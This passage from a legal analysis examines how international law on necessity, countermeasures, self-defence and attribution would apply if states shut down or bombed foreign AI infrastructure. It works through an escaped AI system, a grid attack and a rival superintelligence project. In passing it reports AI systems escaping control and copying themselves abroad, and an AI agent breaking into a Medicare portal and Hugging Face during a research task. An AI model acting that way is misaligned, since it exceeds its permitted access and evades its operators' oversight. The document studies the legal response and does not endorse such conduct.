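Power grids, water supplies and banking would almost certainly count as essential interests, and the Dutch government names all three. It is harder to show that the peril is both grave and imminent. The leading authority on this condition is a dispute over the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dam system on the Danube, which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build in 1977. Hungary stopped work in 1989 because it feared for its groundwater, its wildlife and Budapest's drinking water, and it later pleaded what its lawyers called ecological necessity.

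In its 1997 judgment, the International Court of Justice accepted that the plea of necessity is part of customary law and that Hungary's environment was an essential interest. It also held that a peril can be imminent "however far off it might be" if it is already certain and inevitable. Hungary's plea failed because the dangers it feared were not certain enough. The Court noted that Hungary itself had repeatedly spoken of uncertainties and asked for more studies, and that a committee of its Academy of Sciences had said a reliable forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after construction. Both governments filed extensive scientific evidence, but the judges saw no need to decide whose was better, because merely fearing a possible peril was not enough.

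Under this ruling, a superintelligence catastrophe five years away could count as imminent, but the state invoking necessity would have to show that the catastrophe was certain to happen if it did nothing. Even MIRI, which wants an international halt, says only that superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic. A government that had publicly called for more research into the risks would also have given its opponents evidence that it had doubts, much as Hungary did.

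The Commission's commentary is slightly less strict, allowing some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. The Tallinn experts went further and adopted a last-chance test like the disputed one in the law of self-defence. Arimatsu and Schmitt defend this test for a state that has reliable intelligence of a planned cyber operation and reasonable grounds to think it will not get another chance to stop it. Schaller objects that the test makes the plea of necessity easy to abuse and may not reflect customary law.

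Caroline Foster, whose work Schaller discusses, would interpret imminence more loosely when the uncertainty is scientific, such as whether a chemical will react, than when it concerns what a person will decide. An escaped AI system doesn't fit neatly into either category, because engineers can in principle study the software that produces its behaviour but cannot reliably predict how it will respond to circumstances. If a court treated it like a chemical, the acting state could act earlier. Schaller opposes giving states the same latitude over unidentified malicious code because of the risk of escalation. His objection seems at least as strong for AI, since a mistaken shutdown could alarm a rival that depends on the system.

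### The only way, and the host's own interests

States pleading necessity have usually lost because they could not show that the breach was the only way to avert the danger. James Crawford, who guided the articles through their final stage, insisted that "'only' means 'only'". Hungary could have dumped gravel in the river to protect its bed, or purified Budapest's water. Both would have cost more, but the International Court of Justice held that the expense did not matter. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's barrier in the occupied Palestinian territory, the court also doubted that the chosen route was Israel's only means of protecting itself.

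A state whose power grid was under attack would therefore have to try its own defences first, even if they were slow and expensive. It could disconnect the affected controls from the internet, block the traffic or restore the software from backups. Disconnecting the controls would not be a real alternative if it would black out the country anyway. The acting state would normally also have to ask the host for help. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, most of the Tallinn experts thought that a feasible offer of help from another state would rule out the plea too, while a minority would consider only what the endangered state could do for itself.

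Lahmann worries that judges with months to study an incident will always find an option that officials missed. He suggests that states write emergency plans that progress from harmless steps to intrusive ones. Under his proposal, a court should give the benefit of the doubt to a government that openly followed such a plan, even if a gentler measure turned out to have been enough. This is a sensible proposal for AI, and it would also make governments decide in advance whom to contact before breaking into a system.

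A shutdown must also be capable of averting the danger. The acting state doesn't need to be sure of success, but if the system has copied itself to a dozen countries, switching off one copy may achieve nothing. A state that tried to shut down every copy would have to justify breaching its obligations to each host state.

Arimatsu and Schmitt explain that a plea of necessity also fails if the response would seriously impair an essential interest of another state, even when the danger to the acting state is far greater. Commercial data centres serve many customers, so if a shutdown also took down the host state's hospitals or payment system, the acting state could not rely on necessity by arguing that it had prevented something worse.

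Schaller doubts whether this condition belongs to customary law, because states in the older cases rarely compared their interests with anyone else's. He reads the 1997 judgment as not clearly endorsing it. But in paragraph 52, the International Court of Justice listed it among five conditions and stated that they "reflect customary international law", though Schaller is right that the Court cited no practice to support this. A government would still be taking a bad risk if it assumed it could ignore the effects on the host state's hospitals.

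### A state that helped create the danger

A state that raced to build advanced AI may be unable to plead necessity because it contributed to the danger. The Commission says that a contribution defeats the plea only if it is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". Hungary's plea also failed on this ground. The Court held that even if a state of necessity had existed, Hungary had helped to bring it about by act or omission. Hungary had signed a protocol in February 1989 to finish the dams sooner, months before it suspended the work.

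A similar argument could arise over AI. Suppose the acting state had subsidised its own laboratories to beat the host's, relaxed their safety rules and refused talks on mutual limits. If the host's project then became dangerous because its engineers had skipped safety tests to keep up, the host could argue that the acting state had caused the haste. The acting state could reply that the race had many causes and that the engineers chose to skip the tests. Some commentators would require fault, such as negligence, as well as a causal link, which would help a government that had competed but had also offered inspections or a joint slowdown.

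Poor security at home raises a similar problem. The Tallinn experts thought that a state does not lose the plea of necessity merely because it failed to protect its own networks. Lahmann at least partly disagrees. He thinks neglect should count as one factor, because UN bodies have urged states to secure critical infrastructure since 2004. On his view, a government that had left its grid controls exposed to the internet for years would have a weaker case for breaking into foreign servers once an AI system found those controls.

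The condition that a state must not have contributed to the danger is hardest to meet for the states best able to carry out a shutdown, because the leading cyber powers include the leading AI developers. A small country with no AI industry could meet it more easily but might need an ally's hackers. Arimatsu and Schmitt explain that lawyers have not settled whether an ally may help. If necessity *justifies* the act, the act is lawful and others can join in. If necessity only *excuses* the endangered state, the ally would be responsible for its own breach. The first view would also create a loophole, since a superpower that had helped cause the danger could act at the request of a smaller ally that had not.

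### The Torrey Canyon and the treaty that followed

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground in international waters off Cornwall. After several attempts to contain the spill failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Neither the owner nor any government protested. Britain gave no legal justification at the time, but stressed the extreme danger and the failure of everything else it had tried. The Commission later cited the episode as an example of necessity.

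This case is a weak precedent for bombing a data centre. The ship was a wreck outside any state's territory, the oil was already reaching the coast, and nobody disputed the danger. A data centre is in the host state's territory and may have staff inside.

The convention that governments agreed in 1969, about two and a half years later, is more useful because it turned a vague excuse into a procedure. It lets a coastal state act on the high seas against grave and imminent pollution after a shipping accident. The state must normally consult the ship's flag state first and notify the owners and others whose interests are at risk, though in extreme urgency it can act at once. Its measures must be proportionate to the damage, and it must pay compensation if it goes too far.

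Schaller proposes using this convention as a model for cyber emergencies, perhaps starting with a non-binding code. For AI, such a code could list a contact in each country and specify what evidence to send and how long the acting state must wait for an answer. It would be harder to negotiate than the oil convention because it would concern computers on a state's own territory. But it would be much less ambitious than MIRI's treaty, since the parties wouldn't have to agree to limit AI or allow bombing.

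### Why the plea does not normally excuse force

Article 26 bars a state from using necessity, or any of the other excuses in the articles, to justify breaching a peremptory rule. Most lawyers consider the ban on force to be such a rule. The Commission's commentary also says that Article 25 is not meant for matters that the primary rules already regulate, particularly the use of force. If a state that could not prove an armed attack could plead necessity instead, the limits on self-defence would achieve very little.

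Arimatsu and Schmitt argue instead that only the ban on aggression is peremptory, because a peremptory rule allows no exceptions and the ban on force has some. This would leave room for minor force that is not aggression. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether necessity could ever justify force. Some argued that it could not, because force always harms an essential interest of the other state. Others would allow it in limited circumstances, since a state might otherwise have no remedy against a cyber operation that was not an armed attack and that it could not trace to a government.

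The minority can also draw on the Commission's 1980 commentary, which left open whether necessity could excuse limited incursions that fell short of aggression, including one to neutralise a source of trouble that threatened to spread across a border. An escaped AI system fits that description fairly well, but the Commission did not endorse such incursions.

State practice on invoking necessity to justify force is thin. Belgium invoked it for its military intervention in the Congo in 1960, and again in May 1999, after Yugoslavia had sued it and nine other NATO members over the bombing campaign during the Kosovo war. Belgium's main argument was that the campaign did not breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. As a fallback, its lawyers argued that necessity excused any breach, because NATO was protecting people from a humanitarian catastrophe and the values at stake ranked higher than the rule.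 The International Court of Justice never ruled on the necessity argument. It refused Yugoslavia's request for an emergency order and dismissed the case in 2004 for lack of jurisdiction.

Belgium's pleading shows that a government can make the argument in public, but the argument would do little to justify a missile strike on a data centre. Belgium was describing killings and expulsions that were already happening, whereas a state acting in Case 2 or 3 would be predicting harm. The argument would be more useful for defending a remote shutdown that went slightly too far, for instance by permanently disabling the computers. Even then, the state would be relying on a minority view, and it could avoid the problem by choosing a method that the host could reverse.

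### Countermeasures against the host state

A state can take countermeasures only after another state has broken international law, and only to make that state comply again, not to punish it. The host state could have broken the law by launching the AI attack itself, or by letting the attack continue when it could have stopped it, which would breach its duty of due diligence. Some governments, including Israel's, deny that this duty applies to cyber operations.

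Articles 49 to 54 of the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set detailed limits on countermeasures. Under Article 52, the acting state must first call on the host to meet its obligations, then notify it of the decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. Article 52(2) makes an exception for urgent countermeasures needed to preserve the acting state's rights. Read literally, the exception removes only the duty to notify and negotiate, so even in an emergency the acting state should call on the host to stop, though this could be a message sent minutes beforehand. Britain has said it does not always have to give notice before a covert cyber countermeasure, since a warning could reveal the method or let the target defend itself.

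Countermeasures must, as far as possible, allow the acting state to resume performing its own obligations afterwards. This favours suspending an AI system over deleting it. The acting state could cut the system's network connection or lock the accounts that run it, then restore access once the host state had dealt with the problem. Deleting the only copy of a model that had cost billions of dollars to train would be much harder to defend. But because the rule applies only "as far as possible", a state could argue that a system able to undo a temporary lock required a more permanent measure.

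A countermeasure must also be commensurate with the injury. In self-defence, a state may use the force reasonably needed to end the attack, but the limit on a countermeasure depends on the harm already suffered and the rights involved. Arimatsu and Schmitt point out that a response capable of ending a hostile operation may still be unlawful because it is excessive. In the Danube dispute, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into its own canal after Hungary withdrew, and Slovakia later suggested that this could count as a countermeasure. The Court agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty but found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. Shutting down an entire data centre would almost certainly be excessive if an AI agent had only read some files, as in the Medicare incident.

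Article 50 bars countermeasures that involve force, so a missile strike cannot be justified as a countermeasure, whatever the host state has done. Countermeasures are also lawful only against the state that committed the wrong. If a shutdown also cuts off customers in other countries, the acting state may need a separate legal excuse towards their governments, and necessity is the obvious one.

### A remote shutdown in each of the three cases

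The shutdown is easiest to justify in Case 1. The system is already attacking the power grid, so an essential interest is in grave danger and no forecast is needed. The host cannot stop the attack within hours, so it has probably not breached its duty of due diligence. Without a breach, the acting state cannot take countermeasures, but it can plead necessity. If the host could stop the attack but refused, the acting state could justify the shutdown as a countermeasure instead, or rely on both grounds. It would still have to show that its own engineers could not protect the grid and that the shutdown spared the data centre's other customers as far as possible. Its argument would be stronger if it stopped only the attacking system and told the host immediately.

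In Case 2, necessity and countermeasures are both weak grounds. The escaped system has hurt no one, and a host that has examined the evidence and judged the system safe has probably not broken any rule by leaving it running. Necessity requires a clearly established peril, but the two governments' experts disagree. The Danube judgment doesn't mean that one dissenting expert defeats the plea. A court could find the peril established if the acting state had solid technical evidence, such as logs showing the system preparing an attack, and the host offered only its confidence that the system was safe. Without such evidence, the acting state would do better to argue that a brief, reversible shutdown breaches no rule at all, which Britain might accept but France and the African Union would not.

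Case 3 fails almost every condition. The rival's project has broken no rule, so the acting state cannot justify a shutdown as a countermeasure. The harm depends on decisions the rival has not yet made, so it is hard to call it certain and inevitable. The acting state could still negotiate, or restrict exports of chips and other technology where its treaties allow. It has probably been racing too. The project may also be an essential interest of the rival. By January 2026 more than 50 countries had launched nearly 130 initiatives to build AI free of foreign control, according to figures Kurosaki cites. Even Britain might object to a shutdown, because disabling a government's flagship programme to force it to change course looks like unlawful intervention.

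A treaty could change the answer in Case 3 without authorising any use of force. If both governments had agreed to limit the computing power used in training, a project that exceeded the limit would breach a duty to the other party. The injured party could then suspend the training run remotely as a countermeasure, subject to the usual limits and to any procedure in the treaty. It would not have to prove that a catastrophe was coming.

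## Whether an AI threat is an armed attack and who answers for it

A government may be able to justify a remote shutdown by pleading necessity alone, but a missile strike must respond to an actual or imminent armed attack unless the host state or the Security Council has agreed to it. The four positions first divide on this point. A government must be able to recognise an attack if it waits for one, or say what it is trying to prevent if it acts early. In an AI emergency it must also say whose attack it is, since the computers may belong to a company that never meant to harm anyone.

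### Applying the scale-and-effects test

The International Court of Justice has never applied its scale-and-effects test to software, so lawyers rely on comparisons with conventional weapons. The Tallinn experts agreed that an operation qualifies as an armed attack if it kills or seriously injures a number of people or significantly damages property. They disagreed about operations that do neither, such as crashing a stock exchange. France said in 2019 that considerable economic damage could be enough.

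The table applies the test to several situations, assuming for now that a state is responsible for the AI system.

| Situation | Use of force? | Armed attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut of a few hours, no deaths | Probably | Doubtful |
| Power cut of several days in winter, with deaths | Yes | Probably |
| Mass theft of data | No | No |
| Mass deletion of data that hospitals or banks need | Possibly | Only if the consequences are severe |
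| Escaped system that has done nothing harmful | No | No |
| Development of superintelligence | No | No |

The National's *When does a cyber attack count as an act of war?* (2026) puts a winter grid shutdown in the top category, along with opening a dam above an inhabited area, because the deaths and destruction would be like those from a missile. That seems right if people die in unheated homes. The article also puts the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in this category. This is harder to accept because, although about 225,000 customers lost power, engineers restored it within hours and no deaths were reported.

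In Case 1, the answer may therefore change during the emergency. A blackout probably does not count as an armed attack after an hour, but probably does after a week in January. The acting state could also argue that many small attacks add up to one large one, a possibility the Court has mentioned but not ruled on. This could matter for AI because one system can carry out thousands of minor intrusions in a day. But the acting state would have to show that the same attacker was behind them.

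Stealing data is unlawful but is not force, however much is taken. Deleting data comes closer to counting as force. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) finds that a growing number of states accept that a cyber operation can be force without physical damage if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Norway and a few others would include serious economic harm. Buchan thinks this goes too far, because the ban on force is meant to stop violence and other rules already cover economic damage.

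The escaped system in Case 2 fails the test because it has had no harmful effects. Buchan concludes from state practice that even a government that deliberately plants in another country's networks software capable of an attack has not used force, though it may have made an unlawful threat. An escaped system that nobody sent is even further from being an armed attack.

Case 3 fails for the same reason, and the rival can also cite the Nicaragua judgment, which held that the only limits on a state's armaments are those it has accepted. A superintelligence project might make a country far more powerful than any weapon has, but it has no effects to measure until someone uses it.

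### Intention and causation in the ban on force

An AI system may do something that the government using it never wanted. Buchan, a law professor at the University of Reading, gives the example of a drone that a state sends to kill a terrorist but that mistakes a civilian for its target. Most scholars think that a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it intended to use force, but they can mean different things by this:

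- The state must have intended to hit the target that it hit.
- It must have intended to use force against the country that suffered it.
- It must have intended to use force against someone, even if the force landed elsewhere.

Most scholars who have studied the question closely prefer the second version. On that view, a state whose spying software unexpectedly disabled a neighbour's computers would not have breached the ban, because it meant only to spy.

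Buchan rejects all three. His main example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which the United States blamed on an outdated map. Other scholars stress that China did not accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force. Buchan replies that China told the Security Council that the attack broke international law "[w]hether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq complained of a breach of the Charter. He also points out that no government's published statement on cyber operations requires intention or negligence for a breach. Australia and New Zealand, for instance, refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected".

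This evidence is only suggestive. None of the three governments cited Article 2(4) over the embassy, and a government may leave intention out of a statement without having decided that it is irrelevant. Buchan's practical argument is better. A state's intention is difficult to prove, and if victims had to prove it, a government could send a badly tested AI system abroad and avoid responsibility under Article 2(4) for whatever it destroyed.

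Buchan relies on causation to keep states from being responsible for every accident. A state is responsible only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct and a reasonable state could have foreseen it. A government that flies a surveillance drone into a forecast storm is responsible if the drone crashes and kills people, but not if freak weather brings it down. Some governments word the foreseeability requirement differently. Norway asks how direct the link is, and the United States asks whether the force was a proximate result. Buchan thinks both tests could exclude harm that was easy to foresee.

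In Buchan's view, a government that deploys AI without adequate testing can foresee almost any result, so it would be responsible for nearly all of them. It would also be responsible if a hacker turned the system against civilians and the government should have known this could happen. But if the system had been thoroughly tested and the hack was unprecedented, the hack would break the chain of causation.

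Buchan thinks current technology is not yet advanced enough for a system sent to copy data to decide to shut down networks instead. The incidents of 2026 make that scenario seem less remote, since the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was working on a research task. They also make such behaviour easier to foresee. In an Agence France-Presse report, the American law professor Ryan Calo said that proving a company could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". He was discussing lawsuits, but a similar argument could apply to a government that deploys such an agent now.

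Buchan's argument concerns systems that states deploy, so it doesn't make a government responsible for a private company's escaped model. And because the argument is about Article 2(4), a state can accept that accidental force is unlawful and still deny that the victim may respond with force.

### Whether an accident can trigger self-defence

There is a good argument that AI leaves the test for an armed attack almost unchanged. The law on the use of force does not regulate how a government reaches its decisions, so it does not matter whether a general or an AI system ordered the attack, or whether the order was a mistake. The damage depends on the weapon and the target, whoever chose them. On this view, an armed attack requires no fault or intention, and the new problems AI creates mostly concern imminence and attribution.

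An unintended attack may trigger self-defence, because the victim needs protection just as much when the attack is a mistake. Most of the Tallinn experts thought self-defence could apply to a spying operation that unexpectedly does serious damage to critical infrastructure, though a minority disagreed.

Those who say that an accident cannot trigger self-defence rely on the Court's 2003 judgment about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. The United States had claimed self-defence after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters and a mine damaged one of its warships. The Court found that the United States had not proved Iran was responsible for the missile. It also noted that whoever fired the missile could not have aimed it at that particular ship, and it saw no evidence that the mines were meant specifically for American vessels. In the earlier Nicaragua case, the Court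 had said that it knew too little about the circumstances and possible motives of some border incursions to treat them as armed attacks. These remarks suggest that intention matters, but the Court has never stated a general rule.

Governments do not usually treat accidents as armed attacks. In March 2022 India launched a missile by mistake and it landed in Pakistan, without killing anyone. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, but did not claim a right of self-defence. A malfunctioning AI system differs from a stray missile because it may keep attacking for hours, for example by cutting off electricity, so there may still be an attack to stop even after its owner has apologised.

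Intention probably matters little while an attack continues and much more once it has stopped. In Case 1, the acting state can see that the grid is failing and does not need to establish the system's goal. If the attack ended and the developer could show that a software error had caused it, the acting state would have trouble arguing that another was coming. A rule that ignored intention entirely would be dangerous between nuclear powers, because a programming mistake could give one of them a legal argument for bombing the other.

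### Why the AI system is not the responsible party

An AI system causes the damage in Case 1, but the law cannot hold the system itself responsible. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) explains that present law limits legal personality to human beings and bodies such as companies, and treats AI as a thing they use. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider how the law should treat future AI systems that might deserve rights, but even they think current language models do not meet the leading criteria for natural personhood, the status human beings have.

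A legislature could give AI limited legal personality, much as it does with companies, perhaps to make it easier to decide who pays for damage. But this would not determine whether a foreign government may use force. A company is a legal person, and its acts are not automatically attributed to the state where it is registered.

### When an AI system's conduct counts as a state's

The articles on state responsibility set out several ways to attribute conduct to a state. The simplest covers the state's own organs, such as the army or an intelligence agency. If a defence ministry's AI system attacks a foreign power grid, the attack is the state's conduct, even if the officials who deployed the system exceeded their authority. Albader (2023) reaches the same conclusion about autonomous weapons that armed forces deploy. She adds that a state might try to excuse a malfunction as *force majeure*,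 an unforeseen event or irresistible force that makes it impossible to comply with a duty. Like the plea of necessity, that excuse does not normally cover a breach of the ban on force.

A state is also responsible for what private bodies do when they exercise public authority that its law has given them, such as when a company runs a prison. If a government had legally delegated the defence of its national networks to an AI company, and the company's agent attacked foreign servers while doing that job, the government would be responsible. Being the company's biggest customer would not by itself make the government responsible.

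The harder cases involve private developers that a government instructs, directs or controls. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels and helped to choose their targets. The Court held that this did not make the rebels' abuses attributable to the United States, which lacked effective control of the operations in which they happened. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of overall control for organised armed groups, but the Court rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007.

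Under the Court's test, a government that subsidises an AI laboratory, gives it cheap electricity and wants it to beat foreign rivals is not responsible for everything the laboratory's models do. It is responsible for an operation if it tells the laboratory to use a model against a particular foreign grid. The case is harder when officials ask for an agent that can weaken a rival and leave the choice of targets to the software. The government might say it never ordered an attack on a hospital, but it is unlikely to avoid responsibility for what an agent does by giving it broad instructions and no limits.

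A state can also become responsible for conduct after it has happened. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The Court held that the seizure was not initially an act of Iran, but became one when Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and the authorities decided to keep the hostages. Similarly, if a host state discovered that a private AI system was attacking its enemy, and decided to protect the system and keep the attack going, it would make the attack its own. Leaving the system running merely because it thought the system was safe would not be enough, because the articles require a state to acknowledge and adopt the conduct as its own.

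None of these rules covers a private laboratory that loses control of its model with no government involvement. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* accepts that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state, and adds that state responsibility usually depends on foreseeable harm, but agents can be unpredictable. Domestic law has a similar gap. The Straits Times reports that law professor Gabriel Weil thinks OpenAI would have been liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law currently treats a break-in by an AI agent very differently. Holding the company liable would still not make the break-in an act of the United States.

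In Case 1, the acting state may not know who is behind the attack while the power is failing, even if it knows where the servers are and so where it might have to act. A UN group of government experts warned in 2015 that an indication that a cyber operation started in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. The attacker might be the host government, a criminal customer of the data centre or a third country that rented the servers to hide its involvement.

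### The host's duty under Corfu Channel

Even when an attack is not the host state's own act, the host may have failed in its duty to prevent it. The leading case began in October 1946, when mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel and killed more than 40 sailors. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without deciding who had laid the mines. It found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and that Albania had done nothing to warn the ships. It based this ruling on every state's obligation not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

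The duty depends on knowledge. The Court would not assume that Albania knew about the mines just because it controlled the territory, but it allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, since Britain could not investigate there. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, which counted against it. A host state doesn't watch every rented server that closely, and the Tallinn experts rejected a general duty to monitor networks. An acting state could send the host its evidence, after which the host could no longer claim ignorance. Many lawyers would also find a breach if the host should have known, although that is less settled.

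Once the host state knows of the threat, it must take the steps reasonably available to it. For AI, these might include ordering the data centre to disconnect the system, preserving its logs and answering the acting state's questions. A rich country with a large cyber agency has to do more than a poor one. A host that makes a serious effort and fails has not breached the duty, because the duty does not require it to succeed. According to Just Security, it is only arguable that states have a duty to take care when allowing AI agents to be developed and deployed.

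Case 2 is harder because the host knows about the system but no harm has occurred. Under a separate set of articles on hazardous activities, which the International Law Commission also finished in 2001, states should prevent significant harm across borders. The articles expressly include risks with a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people would describe the risk from an escaped AI system. The host should assess the risk, notify the states likely to be affected and consult them. However, the articles are not a treaty, and it is doubtful whether they apply to software because they cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. A host that had examined the evidence and discussed it openly with the acting state would have a good defence in any case.

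If the host breaches its duty, the acting state may demand compliance and take countermeasures, but it does not gain a right to use force. In *Corfu Channel*, the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines three weeks after the explosions, without Albania's permission and partly to collect evidence. The Court rejected Britain's argument that it was entitled to do this, describing the supposed right of intervention as a "policy of force" that had led to serious abuses in the past. It held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, although it treated Albania's failure to carry out its duties as an extenuating circumstance.

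Britain entered the waters of a state that had failed in its duty, to remove a danger that had already killed British sailors, and still lost on this point. A government that bombed a data centre because the host state had been careless would have a weaker case.

A state's duty to protect people under human rights law does not by itself allow it to strike AI infrastructure abroad. Alexander and Simon argue that states must protect people from catastrophic harm by AI, and that failing to protect civilians from non-state actors, which they think would probably include AI, can sometimes breach international law. That gives a government a strong reason to press the host state to act. But in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice said that even to prevent genocide, a state may act only within the limits of international law.

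### Hosts that are unwilling or unable to act

Supporters of the unwilling-or-unable doctrine think a state can use force against a non-state attacker on the host state's territory even when the host is not responsible for the attack. They point out that Article 51 does not say who must carry out an armed attack. The Security Council also recognised the right of self-defence in resolutions after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which a terrorist group carried out. In 2014 and 2015 the United States, Canada, Turkey and Australia relied on the doctrine in letters to the Council about their operations against Islamic State in Syria.

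Opponents reply that the bombs still fall on the territory of a state that has attacked nobody. At a meeting of Security Council members that Mexico organised in 2021, Mexico and Brazil criticised the doctrine, and China said that force against non-state actors in another country should have that country's consent. France, which took part in the campaign in Syria, said in 2019 that it does not generally accept self-defence against non-state actors whose conduct cannot be attributed, even indirectly, to a state. It made an exception for Islamic State because the group had some features of a state.

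The Court has been cautious about recognising a right of self-defence against non-state groups. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's barrier, it described Article 51 as recognising self-defence when one state attacks another, and noted that Israel did not claim that a foreign state was responsible for the attacks against it. It also noted that the threat came from territory Israel controlled, so the opinion does not clearly settle what happens when a group attacks from another country. Three of the judges criticised the suggestion that the attacker must be a state.

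The following year, in the Uganda case, the Court found that the Congo was not responsible for the rebel attacks that Uganda complained of. It rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence and said it therefore did not need to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Judges Simma and Kooijmans thought the Court should have decided that question, and that such a right can exist. The Court also rejected Uganda's complaint that the Congo had tolerated rebels in a remote border area before May 1997, because a lack of action there did not prove toleration. A state can therefore be unable to stop an attack without having done anything wrong.

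This is roughly the position of the host in Case 1, which wants to help but cannot stop the AI system within hours. The American legal scholar Ashley Deeks proposed in 2012 that a victim should first seek the host's cooperation, ask it to deal with the threat and give it adequate time. She had armed groups in mind, and a government can often give its neighbour days or weeks to deal with those. If an AI system will black out a country by tonight, a competent host that needs until tomorrow is in practice unable to stop the attack. But if being slower than software always made a host "unable", almost every state would qualify, and the exception would apply wherever there was a data centre.

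The doctrine is also less necessary when the host is willing to help, because the host can invite the acting state's engineers in, consent to a remote shutdown or tell the operator to cut the power. A missile strike would be plausible under the doctrine only if the host could do none of this in time. If the host had refused permission for a strike, it would be odd to treat the refusal as proof that it was unwilling to stop the attack, since it might have preferred a method that did not kill its citizens.

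It is also unclear whether an AI system can count as a non-state attacker under the doctrine. Lawyers are only starting to discuss this. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 blog post by Future of Citizenship, directly addresses the use of force against rogue AI. If a terrorist group launched the system, the group is the attacker. If nobody launched it, a supporter of using force could argue that Article 51 requires only an armed attack and that the effects are the same. An opponent could answer that a wildfire can also cross a border and destroy a power station, yet nobody thinks it commits an armed attack. An AI system that picks targets and works around defences is much more like an attacker than a fire is, but no state or court has yet accepted that software acting on nobody's behalf can trigger Article 51.

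## What states accepted after earlier preventive strikes

A government that wanted to bomb a foreign AI project could argue that states' conduct since 1945 has widened the right of self-defence. Israel and the United States have attacked suspected nuclear weapons programmes before any weapon existed, and other governments' reactions have become milder since the first such attack in 1981. However, milder reactions change the law only under certain conditions.

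### How practice could change the rule

A common practice among states becomes customary law only if they believe the law requires or permits it. Governments often greet visiting presidents with military bands, but no government thinks the law requires this, so the practice has not become customary law.

Customary law can change too, often after a state breaks the old rule and others accept or reject what it did. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) adds that the state must be proposing a new rule that would apply to everyone. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in its Nicaragua judgment. A state that defends its use of force by claiming an existing exception confirms the rule, even if the defence is a bad one. If it claims a new right instead, the law may begin to change, provided that other states share the claim in principle. A government's statements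 to the Security Council after an attack are therefore important evidence of which kind of claim it is making.

Silence from other governments is weak evidence that they accepted a strike as lawful. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a failure to react over time can show acceptance, but only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. A government may keep quiet for reasons unrelated to the law, such as not knowing what happened or depending on the attacker for its own defence.

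Because the ban on force is a peremptory rule, supporters of early strikes usually argue that state practice has changed the meaning of self-defence, not the ban itself. This argument is still difficult to make, because it requires practice showing that the Charter's parties agree on the new reading.

### Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq had loaded it with fuel. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep this promise. Israel believed Iraq intended to use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs.

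Israel openly claimed self-defence for its 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Its ambassador to the UN, Yehuda Blum, argued that the nuclear age had broadened the concept of self-defence. The Israeli government also argued that it had to strike before the reactor was running, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

Twelve days after Israel attacked Iraq's nuclear reactor, all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the attack (voting record, UN Security Council, *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)*, 1981). The Council called it a "clear violation" of the Charter and a serious threat to the whole inspection system (UN Security Council, *Resolution 487 (1981)*, 1981). It noted the IAEA's testimony that safeguards in Iraq had worked satisfactorily. It also called on Israel, which had never joined the NPT,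 to open its own facilities to inspection. The Council considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress" but imposed no sanctions.

The delegates' reasons differed more than their votes. The British delegate said that Iraq had not attacked Israel and that there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity, which is close to Webster's formula from the *Caroline* affair. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government found a violation solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On her reasoning, a strike after failed negotiations might be lawful. Israel told the Council in 2025 that diplomacy had failed, and the United States said the same in 2025 and 2026.

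Osirak remains the clearest precedent against preventive strikes. Israel publicly claimed a legal right to attack, the main facts were known, and the Security Council rejected the claim in a unanimous resolution. Supporters of later strikes can reply that Iraq had passed its inspections, so the resolution does not settle whether a state that fails them may be attacked. That distinction is fair, but the Council did not give Iraq's record as the reason the attack was unlawful. The New Region reported that Iran relied on the resolution in its June 2025 complaint to the UN. Iran's foreign minister cited it again in April 2026, along with several IAEA resolutions (Araghchi 2026).

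### Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor, 2007

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. In April 2008, American officials said it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. In 2011, the IAEA concluded that it was very likely a reactor that Syria, as an NPT member, should have declared.

Israel offered no legal justification for its 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria and did not officially admit it until 2018. Syria complained to the UN that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but it denied having a reactor and did not push for a condemnation. North Korea protested. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, criticised Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could examine it. Most other governments, including Arab ones, said little, and the UN Security Council adopted no resolution.

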